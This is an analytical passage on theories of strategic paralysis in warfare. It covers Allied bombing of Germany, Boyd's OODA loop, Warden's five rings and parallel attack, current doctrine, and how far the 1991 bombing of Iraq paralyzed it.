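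The fourth premise, that the stoppage outlasts repair and adaptation, held only because the Allies kept renewing the damage, much as Soviet theorists had planned to do on land. The Survey concluded that no single attack permanently put an indispensable industry out of action. Individual factories were sometimes less resilient, and one raid in August 1944 put the Opel truck plant at Brandenburg, one of three that made most of Germany's trucks, out of action for good. But at Leuna repairs took only days, so the Allies had to control the air and keep bombing the plant for months.

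They could not have done this early in the war. More than four-fifths of the tonnage that Allied heavy bombers dropped on occupied Europe fell in 1944 and 1945. The Allies lost about 40,000 aircraft and nearly 160,000 airmen in the air war in Europe.

Meanwhile, Allied armies were capturing sources of oil and steel that Germany needed to recover. Soviet troops occupied Romania, Germany's main foreign source of oil, in August 1944. Monthly steel production in Germany and the occupied countries fell by 1.57 million tons between July and December, and lost territory accounted for 490,000 tons of that. The armies also turned fuel shortages into defeats, because German units under attack could not wait for more fuel. In February and March 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks against a Soviet bridgehead on the Vistula. The tanks ran out of gasoline, and the Soviets overran them.

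Harrison concludes that economic warfare and combat worked together and that neither could replace the other. The Survey gave air power more credit. It judged that by early 1945, before the Allies had invaded Germany itself, the German armies would have had to stop any effective fighting within a few months. That may be true, but by then the Germans had been fighting large armies in the east, in Italy and in France, and that fighting had used up much of what the bombing prevented Germany from replacing. The Survey also acknowledged that Allied troops overran the German front lines before the economic collapse had its full effect there.

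## Acting faster than the enemy can decide: Boyd's OODA loop

Germany withstood years of bombing partly because it had time to reorganize between raids. John Boyd, the fighter pilot whom Fadok associates with paralysis of the mind, wanted to deny an enemy that time. Its responses would then come too late, and its organization would start to break down.

Boyd published almost nothing. After retiring from the US Air Force in 1975, he presented his ideas in briefings that lasted hours, and he kept rewriting the slides. In 2018, after his death, the Air Force's university press published a 1987 version of them as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. Its longest part, "Patterns of Conflict", covers warfare from Sun Tzu to modern guerrillas.

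### From the cockpit to the headquarters

Frans Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore, traces Boyd's theory to air combat in his introduction to *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), an edition of Boyd's talks. Boyd credited American success against the MiG-15 in Korea to good training, a cockpit with a clear view and an aircraft that could switch maneuvers quickly. In the 1970s the F-16 prototype easily beat a rival aircraft that Boyd's calculations had rated about equal. The F-16 could switch maneuvers faster, so the other pilot was responding to a turn that his opponent had already abandoned.

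Boyd described what each side does in a fight as a cycle of four steps, whose initials give the OODA loop. For Halvia's general staff, one cycle might go like this:

1. Observe: reports arrive that foreign troops are landing on a beach.
2. Orient: the staff works out whether this is a raid, a feint or an invasion.
3. Decide: it chooses a response.
4. Act: the brigades receive their orders and move, which changes the situation and starts the cycle again.

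In *Organic Design for Command and Control* (2026 edition), a shorter briefing from the 1980s, Boyd equated this loop with command and control. He called orientation the most important step because it affects the other three. People interpret events through their culture, past experience and recent circumstances, and this determines what they look for and which responses occur to them. French generals in 1940 expected breakthroughs to slow down, so they saw no need to hurry. If Halvia's staff has wrongly decided that the landing is a raid, it will send scouts to count boats on that beach and won't look for a second landing elsewhere, and deciding faster won't correct the mistake.

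The attacker therefore tries to damage the enemy's orientation. Boyd defined disorientation as a mismatch between the events a person observes or expects and the events they must react to. Shock is a paralyzing form of disorientation caused by extreme or violent change in a short time. Speed can create such mismatches, but so can deception, unfamiliar methods and sudden changes of direction.

### Six hours against twenty-four

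Suppose the neighbor completes a cycle in 6 hours and Halvia's staff needs 24. Both start at hour 0, when the neighbor lands a small force north of the port.

| Hour | The neighbor's move | Halvia's orders taking effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lands a small force north of the port | None |
| 6 | Lands its main force south of the port | None |
| 12 | Blocks the railway from the east | None |
| 18 | Enters the port from the south | None |
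| 24 | Abandons the northern beach and digs in around the port | Attack the northern beach |

At hour 24, Halvia's brigades attack a beach that the neighbor has just left, because their orders are based on the situation at hour 0 and the neighbor has made four moves since then. The staff begins new orders based on what it sees at hour 24, but these won't take effect until hour 48. Just before then, the brigades are acting on information nearly 48 hours old, while the neighbor's troops never act on information more than 12 hours old.

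Halvia can't solve this by issuing orders more often. If separate teams of officers staggered their 24-hour cycles by six hours, the brigades would get new orders every six hours, but each set would still be based on information a day old, and the brigades might spend the battle turning around on the road.

Boyd expected such delays to turn into disorder. A brigade commander who has attacked an empty beach may conclude that the staff doesn't know what is going on, and wait for confirmation before obeying the next order. The staff gets reports that contradict its plan and may start to doubt the people sending them. Both reactions slow the next cycle.

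A faster cycle helps little when the right response stays the same. In this example, if the port were the only thing the neighbor could want, an order to defend it would be as good at hour 48 as at hour 0. Halvia's delay hurts it only because the neighbor keeps changing what the right response is.

### Why Boyd would cut the connections

Clausewitz advised commanders to trace the enemy's power back to a single center of gravity, if possible, and concentrate on it. Boyd objected that this overlooked the possibility of paralyzing the enemy. He wanted to strike the "tendons, connections, and activities" that hold a larger system together, so that it would break up into what he called many non-cooperative centers of gravity.

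If the neighbor destroys Halvia's headquarters but the links between the brigades survive, a deputy can take over and direct the same eight brigades. If it cuts the links instead, every headquarters survives and the brigades are as strong as before, but each acts on its own idea of what is happening, and they make one another's work harder. One withdraws to protect the capital, while the brigade beside it advances toward the coast with nobody guarding its flank.

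Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, contrasts this with John Warden's approach of hitting many nodes at once. In a 1989 talk, Boyd told his audience to find "those bonds, those connections that permit that organic whole to exist." Price adds a practical reason of his own, that connections may be easier to attack because defenders usually guard their important nodes. This won't hold for every network. Where there are many spare links, Price suggests an attacker could send false information over them instead. Fuller wanted to leave the German telephone lines alone for a similar reason.

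Many of the connections Boyd had in mind were bonds between people. *Organic Design* begins with American failures such as the evacuation of Saigon and the attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980. Boyd complained that the armed forces had responded by buying more sensors, computers and communications equipment. He thought that people who had trained and served together could coordinate with few words, because they trusted one another and read situations in much the same way. Without these bonds, he wrote, "we magnify friction, produce paralysis, and get system collapse." An attacker might therefore do more damage by making Halvia's officers suspect one another than by destroying their telephone exchange.

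### Speed or adaptability?

In the popular version of the theory, the side with the faster loop wins. In the 1990s the US Joint Chiefs of Staff adopted something close to this in *Joint Vision 2010*, promising American forces "OODA-loop dominance". According to Polk's *A Critique of the Boyd Theory*, most of the services used the four steps just to describe how command works, and only the Marine Corps accepted the fuller theory.

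Boyd was partly responsible for this. *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, an article on a website devoted to his ideas, points out that he talked about operating inside an enemy's loop from the mid-1970s but never wrote down what the loop was. In 1989 he was still describing four steps in a row. In the 1990s he finally drew the full diagram, in which orientation also feeds back into observation and action.

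Osinga argues that Boyd's real subject was adaptability. Each side tries to keep its own ability to adjust to events and to deprive the other of it. Speed is one way to do this, and it matters most in tactics. Even there, an attacker who always moves at the same fast pace becomes predictable, so Boyd wanted attackers to vary their pace. Quick decisions also achieve nothing unless troops can carry them out in a way that threatens the enemy.

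Countries adapt more slowly than battalions and in more ways, so Osinga gives isolation a larger role at that level. A government that has lost touch with its allies, its people and its forces keeps acting on an outdated view of the world and has fewer chances to discover the error. To avoid this, Boyd's own side would need open communication, officers with varied backgrounds and enough trust to let junior commanders act for themselves.

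### Objections and replies

Speed helps only an attacker who perceives the situation correctly. If the neighbor thinks Halvia's reserves are in the north when they are in the south, acting on that belief four times a day moves its troops deeper into danger, and a machine that decided in seconds would only move them there sooner. Boyd's defenders can fairly reply that he put orientation first for this reason. One of Boyd's models was the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish, who spent most of the 1967 war at his subordinates' command posts or flying between them. By listening in on their radio networks, Gavish once corrected an "entirely false" picture of the battle that was forming at a brigadier's headquarters. Gathering information this way was slow, but it prevented a bad decision.

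A defender can also choose a strategy in which tempo hardly matters. Price gives the example of an insurgent who operates slowly and wins by outlasting the enemy. Halvia's government could retreat to the hills and raid the port for ten years, and the neighbor would gain little by revising its plans every six hours. Boyd's own list of successful guerrilla campaigns includes South Vietnam from 1958 to 1975. He attributed guerrilla success to quick raids by small bands, but also to popular support and to isolating the government from its people. Pointing to these other causes is a good defense of Boyd, but it gives up the claim that the faster side wins. Greenwood and Hoffman, retired Marine officers who admire Boyd, concede this in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*. They think strategy depends less on fast decisions than on understanding the right problem.

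Major J. P. Storr, one of the critics Osinga answers, argues that OODA loops don't exist because a real army has many decision processes running at once at different levels. Boyd recognized this in "Patterns of Conflict", which gives every level from platoon to theater its own loop, with longer cycles higher up, where commanders have more to consider. He wanted the higher levels to set the aim and let the lower ones work at their own faster pace.

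The reply preserves Boyd's description of armies, but it also shows how an enemy could resist his strategy. If the commander of a Halvian brigade near the port has been given authority to act and can complete a cycle in four hours, the neighbor is slower than the unit it is fighting, even if it is much faster than the general staff. The neighbor could still gain from the staff's confusion, since one brigade commander can't move the other seven brigades, but it can no longer expect the whole army to stand still. Boyd's theory therefore works best against centralized organizations whose members don't trust one another, and he spent much of his time teaching American officers how to avoid that kind of organization.

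The historical evidence for Boyd's theory is weaker than its influence suggests. Osinga accepts that Boyd used history selectively and sometimes picked cases to confirm what he had seen in air combat. Greenwood and Hoffman also acknowledge some bias, but they reject as overblown one critic's charge that Boyd was a "blind strategist" who read history fraudulently. Boyd's table of blitzkrieg campaigns does include five failures alongside twelve successes, and he devoted slides to how a defender could beat each method.

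The table still can't show that a faster loop caused the victories. It counts the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 as a success, but the Czechoslovak government had ordered its army not to resist. It also counts North Africa in 1941–42, which includes Rommel's failed dash into the British rear. Boyd also doesn't compare these victories with campaigns in which the attacker had a similar advantage in numbers and surprise but no advantage in tempo. Replacing speed with adaptability makes the theory harder to test, because historians usually judge which side adapted better after they know which side won. Someone would have to measure how quickly and accurately each side responded during the campaign, and check whether this predicted the result.

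### How long the confusion lasts

The fourth premise of the paralysis argument requires a stoppage that outlasts repair and adaptation. Boyd gave no figure for how long disorientation lasts, but the Halvia example provides a rough estimate for confusion caused by delay alone.

Suppose the neighbor runs short of fuel and makes no moves after hour 24. Halvia's staff sees its final positions then, and the orders that take effect at hour 48 fit the situation. If the neighbor makes one more move at hour 30, the staff doesn't take it into account until its next cycle begins at hour 48, and the right orders take effect at hour 72. So the confusion ends one to two of Halvia's cycles after the neighbor stops changing the situation. If the neighbor needs four days to land its army and dig in, it has to keep surprising Halvia until hour 54, with ten moves in a row that each make Halvia's latest orders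 wrong.

Boyd called for surprise and shock "again, again, again", but he warned in one of his slides that an attacker who must repeatedly shift its forces will find it hard to keep up the pace and stay coordinated. He advised defenders to exploit this by using scouts to find the direction of the attack, holding mobile forces in reserve, and hitting the attacker's flanks and supplies until it slows down.

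He also believed confusion could become self-sustaining. His slides list "uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic, chaos", and Price reads this as a spiral in which recovery gets slower and harder at each stage. Osinga also argues that a small early error can grow, so the attacker needs only an initial advantage and a way to stop the enemy from compensating for it. This is plausible for an army whose soldiers have begun to flee. But neither Price nor Osinga says how much disorder an organization can suffer and still recover, and stopping the enemy from compensating is exactly what the fourth premise requires.

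Boyd's table suggests that large countries can recover from severe defeats. It lists the German campaigns in Russia in 1941 and the summer of 1942 as successes, and those of the following winters as failures. The Soviet Union twice lost huge forces to fast German advances and fought back effectively within months. Boyd's instructions for blitzkrieg include a step that the popular version leaves out, in which the attacker surrounds the isolated units and captures or destroys them. This prevents the units from rejoining the fight when communications return, but it requires an army.

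## The enemy as a system: Warden's five rings and parallel attack

Boyd's attacker still needed an army to capture or destroy the units it had confused. John Warden, the air force colonel whom Fadok associates with paralysis of the body, thought aircraft could often win without an army. *The Enemy as a System* (Warden, 1995) told strategists to give up the idea that war is mainly a clash of armed forces. In Warden's view, an attacker can damage parts of the enemy's system until the enemy's leaders change their minds, or make resistance physically impossible. He called the second result strategic paralysis.

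Warden summed up his reasoning in an equation:

Physical × Morale = Outcome

The outcome is how much the enemy can achieve. Suppose Halvia scores 10 for its equipment and supplies and 10 for its morale, which multiply to give an outcome of 100. If bombing cuts the physical score to 0.5, the outcome falls to 5, and morale would have to rise twentyfold to make up the loss. Warden preferred physical targets because an attacker can in theory learn everything about a power station, while people are unpredictable. He offered no way to measure either quantity, so the equation isn't evidence for his theory.

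### The five rings

Warden divided every enemy into five parts and drew them as concentric rings, with the most important in the middle. His table of examples included a country, a drug cartel and the human body.

| Ring, from the center outward | In Halvia | In a drug cartel | In the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The president, the general staff and their communications | The leader, with communications and security | The brain, eyes and nerves |
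| System essentials | Electricity, fuel, food and money | The coca supply and the means of processing it | Food, oxygen and the vital organs |
| Infrastructure | Railways, roads, the port and most factories | Roads, airways and sea lanes | Blood vessels, bones and muscles |
| Population | Three million people | Growers, processors and distributors | Cells |
| Fielded forces | The eight brigades | Street soldiers | White blood cells |

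Warden's second ring covers only what a country cannot do without, which for most modern countries means electricity and oil products. In 1995 he called it "organic essentials", because people kept confusing it with ordinary industry under its earlier name, "key production".

Warden put leadership at the center because only leaders can make concessions or direct a country at war. He also relied on the comparison with the body, arguing that a machine can take over from the heart or lungs but that nothing can replace the brain.

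The order of the rings also reflects how many targets each contains. A country has one or two top leaders, a few dozen essential facilities, many roads and factories, and millions of people. The armed forces are fewer than the population but built to survive attack. A bomb should therefore achieve more the closer it falls to the center. Warden gave a poor example of this, the American raid on Libya in 1986. He claimed that a handful of bombs around Muammar Qadhafi drove him to make concessions, but a court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer of blowing up an American airliner over Scotland in 1988.

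Warden admitted that killing the leader had become difficult, but he thought the attacker could instead cut the leader's communications, or damage the surrounding rings until the leader gave in or had nothing left to fight with. Electricity was a favorite target because civilian life, industry and military communications all depend on it. Warden expected most governments to make concessions once they lost it, unless the stakes were very high.

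These aims can conflict, because a leader who has been cut off cannot order a surrender.

### Rings within rings

Each part of the system has five rings of its own. Halvia's electricity supply has a control center, fuel and generators, transmission lines, workers, and repair crews. A brigade has a commander with a radio, stocks of fuel and ammunition, supply roads, support staff, and fighting troops. A planner starts with the whole country and looks inside only the parts that matter for the war's objective. If the neighbor has to deal with a brigade, then under this model it should start with the commander's radio and the fuel, and leave the tanks until last.

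The five-ring model is useful for organizing questions, but it has a weakness as a theory because Warden assumed from the start that every system has a directing center. He applied the model to the solar system, with the sun as its brain. An analyst using a model this flexible will find a center in any enemy, including one whose parts would function well without it.

### Serial and parallel attack

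In *Effects-Based Operations* (2001), David Deptula, an air force officer who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, uses Christmas lights to explain the difference between serial and parallel attack. In a series circuit, the current must pass through each bulb before it reaches the next, while in a parallel circuit all the bulbs light at virtually the same time. Air forces had traditionally fought in series, destroying radars, airfields and missile sites in turn before they could reach their main target.

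A serial attack gives the enemy time to disperse, strengthen defenses around the likely next targets, and send all its repair crews to the latest damage. Warden proposed hitting so many targets at once that these measures would not help.

Suppose Halvia has spread its essential services over 60 sites. One crew can repair a bombed site in ten days, and Halvia has 20 crews. The neighbor can bomb two sites a day for 30 days, or all 60 on the first night.

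| End of day | Sites out of action, two bombed a day | Sites out of action, all bombed on the first night |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 60 |
| 15 | 20 | 40 |
| 25 | 20 | 20 |
| 35 | 10 | 0 |

The neighbor bombs 60 sites either way. In the serial attack, the crews keep up and at least 40 sites are always working. In the parallel attack, nothing works for ten days, and 40 sites have to wait for a crew. Hitting everything at once also removes substitutes. Halvia could replace a broken railway with trucks, but not if it lost its fuel on the same night.

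The effects of the parallel attack also end sooner. Every site is working again by day 35, and Halvia's engineers could improve on this by repairing the most important sites first, so the neighbor has to take advantage of the first ten days or keep bombing.

### Why 1991 looked different

Warden estimated that a country has a few hundred vital targets, each with about ten aimpoints, or spots that a bomb has to hit. At that rate, 300 targets would have about 3,000 aimpoints. In the Second World War, hitting one target could take a thousand aircraft. By 1991, guided bombs could land within a few feet of their aimpoints, and stealth aircraft could reach many targets without a large escort. Deptula compares two attacks from the first hours of the Gulf War. A conventional force sent 41 aircraft so that eight of them could bomb three aimpoints. At the same time, 20 F-117 stealth aircraft went after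 37 aimpoints without such an escort.

By Warden's count, the first day of bombing in Iraq hit three times as many targets as the US Eighth Air Force did in Germany in all of 1943. Deptula counts 152 separate targets in the first day's plan, more than the Eighth Air Force hit in 1942 and 1943 combined.

These numbers show that the attack was far broader than earlier ones, but they exaggerate the contrast. Allied heavy bombers dropped most of their tonnage in 1944 and 1945, so 1943 is a low baseline. Deptula's figure of 152 counts planned targets, and aircraft can miss a planned target or hit one that turns out not to be vital.

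Deptula thinks the planners' aim mattered as much as the technology. They wanted to stop systems from working, which often takes fewer bombs than destroying them. Early on, weapons experts calculated that destroying the bunkers at two Iraqi air defense centers would take eight F-117s per center, which would have used all 16 available to the planners. Then intelligence analysts found four such centers, each with three to five smaller ones under it.

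One planner asked what his own group would do if a 2,000-pound bomb exploded at the other end of their building. He argued that they might survive but would leave. The planners therefore assigned no more than two aircraft loads to each main center, enough to put it out of use while other aircraft flew past. By the start of the war, more F-117s were available, and the first day's plan called for 76 attacks in 42 F-117 sorties.

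This reasoning works best when the attacker only needs a center to stop for a few hours. The officers who leave the building are still alive and can resume work elsewhere, so an attack that destroys less depends more on what happens afterward.

### What an army needs from its capital

Pape became the best-known critic of this approach. He judged that Warden's plan to decapitate Iraq's leadership had "failed completely" (quoted in Miller, *Decapitation strikes*).

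One argument against decapitation is that large armed forces need little direction from the capital. No president or general staff can direct 40,000 soldiers minute by minute, so brigade and battalion commanders make most of the decisions even when every telephone works. The strategic orders they do need from the capital are few and short, such as "Hold the port and do not cross the border." An order like that can travel by military radio, civilian telephone, courier or public broadcast, and the attacker has to block all of these routes. The president may also have given the order before the war.

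Bombing the power supply does not avoid this problem. In *Coercive Air Power*, a chapter of *Bombing to Win*, Pape points out that nearly all military and government facilities have backup generators. Armies also keep fuel reserves and need little electricity in the field. When the national grid fails, the main losses are water pumping, household refrigeration and general manufacturing. Bombing factories rarely affects the fighting in a war that lasts less than six months or a year, because new weapons take so long to produce. An attack meant to paralyze the army can therefore punish mainly civilians.

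Warden's defenders can reply that a few short orders are enough only for simple tasks. Halvia's eight brigades can defend their barracks without hearing from anyone, but moving them all across one bridge, in the right order and with enough fuel, takes constant communication. An army cut off from its capital may therefore fight stubbornly where it stands but be unable to respond to a landing elsewhere. This reply is persuasive, but it reduces Warden's claim to a prediction that the army will be clumsy, and the attacker may still have to fight a clumsy army.

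Pape accepts that bombing can paralyze an army's movements. Before and during the Normandy landings in 1944, Allied aircraft attacked railways, headquarters and supplies behind the German front. Divisions coming from Poland took as long to cover the last 200 miles by road as the first 1,300 by train. The German commander Erwin Rommel complained that his troops' movement was "almost completely paralyzed". Pape counts this as denial because the aircraft attacked what the German army needed for a particular battle, and Allied troops were there to take advantage.

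Air forces use the term "interdiction" for such attacks on an army's supplies and movement. A critique in War on the Rocks argues that the five rings led the US Air Force to neglect long interdiction campaigns, which have a good record, in the hope of making one decisive attack.

### A society is not a body

Warden compares a country's leadership to the brain, but unlike a brain, leaders can be replaced. Military Strategy Magazine makes a related point about attempts to overthrow governments from the air. A ruling order consists of institutions, interests and patronage networks (people who support the government in return for jobs and favors), and these can outlast the people at the top.

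Warden cited Germany, which kept resisting until Hitler died, as a reason for putting leadership in the central ring. But by then Soviet troops were fighting in the center of Berlin and the German army was collapsing, so the example can't show what Hitler's death would have done by itself.

Warden conceded that the model might be less useful when a whole people rises up against an invader, because each person then becomes a separate "strategic entity", able to fight on with whatever is at hand. He called such an uprising a special case that could work only in defense, and he insisted that organized guerrillas still had five rings.

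Guerrillas may have the rings Warden describes, but those rings can be very hard to damage. According to Pape, well over 200,000 communist troops in South Vietnam needed about 380 tons of supplies a day between 1965 and 1968, and only 34 tons of that came from North Vietnam. The guerrillas did have system essentials, as Warden's model says, but American bombers could not cut the supply enough to matter.

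Warden's general defense was that all models simplify and that his gave planners a good place to start. That is fair if they then check how a particular enemy replaces its leaders and supplies its troops. A planner who treats the diagram as a description of the enemy assumes the first and third premises of the paralysis argument, that there are few vital points and that damage to them stops the whole system.

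### An enemy that reacts

The five rings show an enemy as it is before the attack, but an enemy under attack moves its headquarters, hides its equipment and changes its plans. Warden and Deptula both proposed speed as the answer. Warden argued that the more targets an attacker hits in one blow, the harder it is for the enemy to respond. Deptula wrote that planners should strike faster than the enemy can repair damage, adapt or find alternatives. He added that planners should keep checking whether each system still works, and stop bombing any that doesn't.

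This is a strong reply to the Schweinfurt example, in which Germany had four months between raids to reorganize its ball bearing industry. Warden also blamed the poor results of bombing in that war on inaccurate bombs. But a fast attack only limits what the enemy can do after the attack begins. Halvia could still have issued sealed orders, trained deputies or buried spare cables years earlier, and a country whose planners have read Warden has good reason to do all three.

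### The idea in current doctrine

The theory remains official policy in a more cautious form. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-02, Strategic Attack*, released in August 2025, recommends parallel operations because they limit an enemy's ability to adapt and increase "the chance of paralysis or collapse". The Air Force also renumbered the publication to make it more prominent in its doctrine.

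According to the same document, strategic attack alone is unlikely to achieve the desired outcome. It lists several successful parallel operations, including the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003 and Israel's wars of 1956 and 1967. By its account, none achieved complete paralysis, but in each, parallel attacks kept enemy forces from functioning coherently. Ground armies also fought in all of these wars, so they don't show that air attack alone could have produced the result.

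The doctrine also accepts several of the objections to Warden. It lists assuming a "static, unreactive enemy" as a frequent cause of failed analysis, with Schweinfurt as the example. It says that attacks on leaders work best against a single charismatic, authoritarian ruler who would be hard to replace, or against a rigid hierarchy. It notes that US forces have often spared national leaders, partly so that someone would be left to make peace. It also allows American commanders to delegate authority for strategic attacks to subordinates who may lose contact with headquarters, so that the Air Force relies less on its own center and is harder to paralyze.

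The doctrine warns that commanders may give up too early, because damage may build up unseen until an enemy system suddenly fails, as happened with German arms production in 1944. This advice is risky because a failing campaign looks the same from the outside, so commanders need to decide in advance what evidence would persuade them to stop.

Chinese military writers have developed a similar idea, usually translated as system destruction warfare. According to the Mitchell Institute's *Disconnected by Design* (2025), a briefing from an American airpower think tank, China's armed forces drew on lessons from US campaigns and plan to fight in two steps:

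1. Break up the enemy force by deceiving, disrupting and defeating the sensors, communications and command systems that connect it.
2. Strike the isolated parts with long-range precision weapons, and keep up the pressure so that the enemy cannot maneuver, regroup or repair its networks.

The first step rests on much the same assumption as Warden's theory, that a modern force depends on its connections and will stop working as a whole without them. Its focus on connections is closer to Boyd. The assumption is more plausible here because the target is an armed force, not an entire country, and a fleet that has lost its data links has fewer ways to improvise than a society does.

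The second step makes the plan less dependent on paralysis, because China's forces would destroy the units while they were still isolated. They would also keep attacking the networks, expecting the Americans to try to repair them. The Mitchell Institute criticizes current US concepts for presuming a level of connectivity that China has specifically prepared to defeat. It proposes relying instead on stealthy aircraft that can work together while dispersed inside enemy defenses.

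## Whether bombing paralyzed Iraq in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and three days later John Warden's planning staff at the Pentagon began designing an air campaign around the five rings. They named it Instant Thunder, in contrast to Rolling Thunder, the gradual American bombing of North Vietnam in the 1960s. Warden wanted to drive Iraq out of Kuwait mainly by bombing the Iraqi leadership and the systems it relied on. The first version of the plan had 84 targets.

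Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was reluctant to support any plan without a ground offensive, so Instant Thunder became one part of Operation Desert Storm. An American-led coalition bombed Iraq and its army for more than five weeks from January 17, 1991, then attacked on the ground for 100 hours before a ceasefire on February 28.

The fullest account of the bombing is the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). Civilian and military analysts wrote it under Eliot Cohen, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. They had mission records, reconnaissance photographs and reports from inspectors who visited bombed sites, but no access to Iraqi archives.

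### The aim and the effort

A group in Riyadh under Brigadier General Buster Glosson, which included David Deptula, turned Warden's idea into daily orders. In September 1990 the group proposed "decapitating" Saddam Hussein's regime to bring about a change of government. By the time the planners briefed President George H. W. Bush in October, they had reduced this goal to destroying the regime's command and control and disrupting its communication with the Iraqi people. Glosson understood that Bush did not support an open attempt to kill Saddam. The planners also thought one would probably fail, because they believed Saddam rarely slept in the same place more than a few times in a row. On the first night of the bombing they attacked only the places where he was most likely to be, usually with one precision weapon each.

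The change of aim affects how to judge the results. The U.S. Air Force survey acknowledges that the attacks on leadership and communications failed completely by the standard of decapitation. Its analysts found this paradoxical in such a successful war and preferred to ask how much the bombing had disrupted the government. That is a reasonable question, but the failure is not paradoxical if the coalition won for other reasons.

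According to *Operation Desert Storm Air War*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, American aircraft flew about 40,000 ground-attack sorties and dropped bombs at 85 percent of the average daily rate of the American bombing of Germany and Japan. Little of this effort went to the targets Warden favored. The US Air Force survey counts nearly 850 strikes on leadership and communications and about 280 on electricity, together less than 3 percent of the strikes in its database. Adding oil, railways, bridges, missiles, weapons programs and military industry raises the share to only about 15 percent. Most of the other strikes were against Iraq's army. These percentages understate the effort against strategic targets, which received a disproportionately large share of the precision weapons.

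The opening attack was nearly simultaneous, as Warden had hoped. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* cites Deptula's account that the coalition struck more than 50 targets within 90 minutes. The first night's targets included nine power plants. By the second night, aircrew reports and weather satellites showed that most cities in central and southern Iraq were dark.

### Results by target

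The U.S. Air Force survey's findings varied greatly from one kind of target to another.

| Target | Condition by the end of the war |
|---|---|
| Air defenses | Central control broken, but low-altitude guns and heat-seeking missiles still dangerous |
| Leadership | Saddam alive and in power; extent of disruption unknown |
| Communications | Capacity much reduced, but links to Kuwait never completely cut |
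| Electricity | About 88 percent of generating capacity unavailable |
| Oil | About 93 percent of refining capacity shut down; most stored fuel intact |
| Nuclear program | Most elements intact |
| Scud missiles | Fewer launches, but few if any mobile launchers lost |
| Bridges to Kuwait | All the important ones down, with many Iraqi detours around them |

The air defenses came closest to the paralysis Warden had in mind. Missile crews relied on a few control centers to tell them what was coming, and a crew that switched on its radar risked attack by a missile that homed in on the signal. According to the U.S. Air Force survey, the coalition disabled this system and the electricity grid impressively fast by the standards of earlier wars.

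Both were favorable targets. Power plants cannot be moved or hidden, and Iraq had few spares for their generators and transformers. The nuclear program was much harder to hit. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq had dispersed and disguised its facilities and pursued three separate methods of enriching uranium. During the war the Iraqis removed equipment and nuclear material from known sites, and many precise bombs therefore hit nearly empty buildings. By mid-1992 United Nations inspectors had found and destroyed more of Iraq's nuclear and missile programs than the bombing had. The survey concludes more generally that attacks become less effective as targets become more elusive and adaptable, and that they tend to succeed quickly or not at all.

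Communications fell between these extremes. Iraq's network had computerized exchanges, microwave towers, cables along the Tigris and Euphrates, and fiber-optic lines that followed an oil pipeline toward Kuwait. F-117 stealth aircraft hit the top two floors of Baghdad's Al Karakh telephone exchange, where planners knew the switching equipment was. But after two weeks the national network had not collapsed, so the planners moved on to smaller targets, including relay stations, cable vaults and two bridges in central Baghdad that carried fiber-optic cable. Their list of communications targets grew from 56 to 146. Wrecking a relay station often left the fiber-optic line working, because only a hit on the buried junction box would cut it.

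A bomb could also destroy its target without any military effect. Air attacks wrecked the Umm al Aish relay station in Kuwait, including two satellite dishes more than 100 feet across. Inspectors later found marks on the building, beneath the bomb debris, showing that the Iraqis had already removed the electronics through holes cut in the walls. Pilots' reports could not reveal such cases, because pilots generally counted a mission as successful if they had released their bombs under the right conditions. The U.S. Air Force survey found that these reports did not always correspond closely to the damage, let alone to its military value.

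Just before the ground offensive, American intelligence still listed about 45 leadership and communications targets as working. The survey concludes that the regime's ability to function was "neither paralyzed nor broken". But it adds that the bombing must have caused considerable disruption, because officials had to abandon their offices and use backup communications.

The planners had expected the blackout to slow Iraq's commanders by forcing them onto emergency generators, and to weaken Saddam's hold on the public by darkening the cities. The analysts found no hard evidence that it did either. The attack on oil had even less military effect, because most of the Iraqi army was dug in and using little fuel, and the ground war ended before its stocks could run low. So the first premise of the paralysis argument, that the enemy depends on a few vital points, held for the Iraqi grid but not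 for the Iraqi government.

### The Al Firdos bunker

In the fourth week the planners returned to the leadership targets, hoping to finish destroying them. One was the Al Firdos bunker, a two-story shelter in a Baghdad suburb, which they had not bombed earlier because they thought it was unused. In early February, intelligence analysts reported signs that it might have become a command post. Early on February 13, two F-117s each dropped a 2,000-pound bomb on the same point on its roof.

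Families had been sleeping on the bunker's upper floor. Iraqi sources said that 200 to 300 civilians died, more than 100 of them children. Television stations around the world showed the scene that morning. The U.S. Air Force survey maintains that the bunker was a legitimate target and that the planners had no sign of civilians inside.

From then on, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition's commander, personally reviewed every target in central Baghdad. Strikes on leadership targets fell sharply for a week, and the planners could not resume that campaign until the last week of the war. Officials also forbade further attacks on Baghdad's bridges, so the planners could not act when intelligence officers suggested bombing three more to cut the capital's communications with Kuwait.

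These restrictions probably did not save the regime, which had already survived nearly four weeks of bombing. But they show how the fourth premise, that the stoppage outlasts repair and adaptation, can fail for political reasons. The Allies had kept German oil plants out of action by bombing them repeatedly for months, but the coalition became less willing to keep bombing Baghdad after one attack there killed hundreds of civilians.

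### What Iraq could still do

On January 29, after twelve days of bombing, the Iraqi army sent several divisions on a raid toward the Saudi port of Khafji. Its troops entered the town, and coalition forces drove them out within about two days. *Um Al-Ma'arik (The Mother of All Battles)* (Woods, 2008), a study based on captured Iraqi records, reports that Khafji became a centerpiece of training at Iraq's war college. Musings on Iraq's *Review the mother of all battles* (2024) says the battle helps explain why Saddam thought he had won the war.

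He was wrong about that, but several divisions cannot mount a raid together without orders and planning, so Iraq's command was still working after twelve days. Iraq attempted nothing else on that scale before the ground war. This fits the U.S. Air Force survey's judgment that damaged communications had probably made it impossible for Baghdad to direct complex operations as they unfolded. It also fits the simpler explanation that Iraq had learned at Khafji what aircraft could do to its columns on the move.

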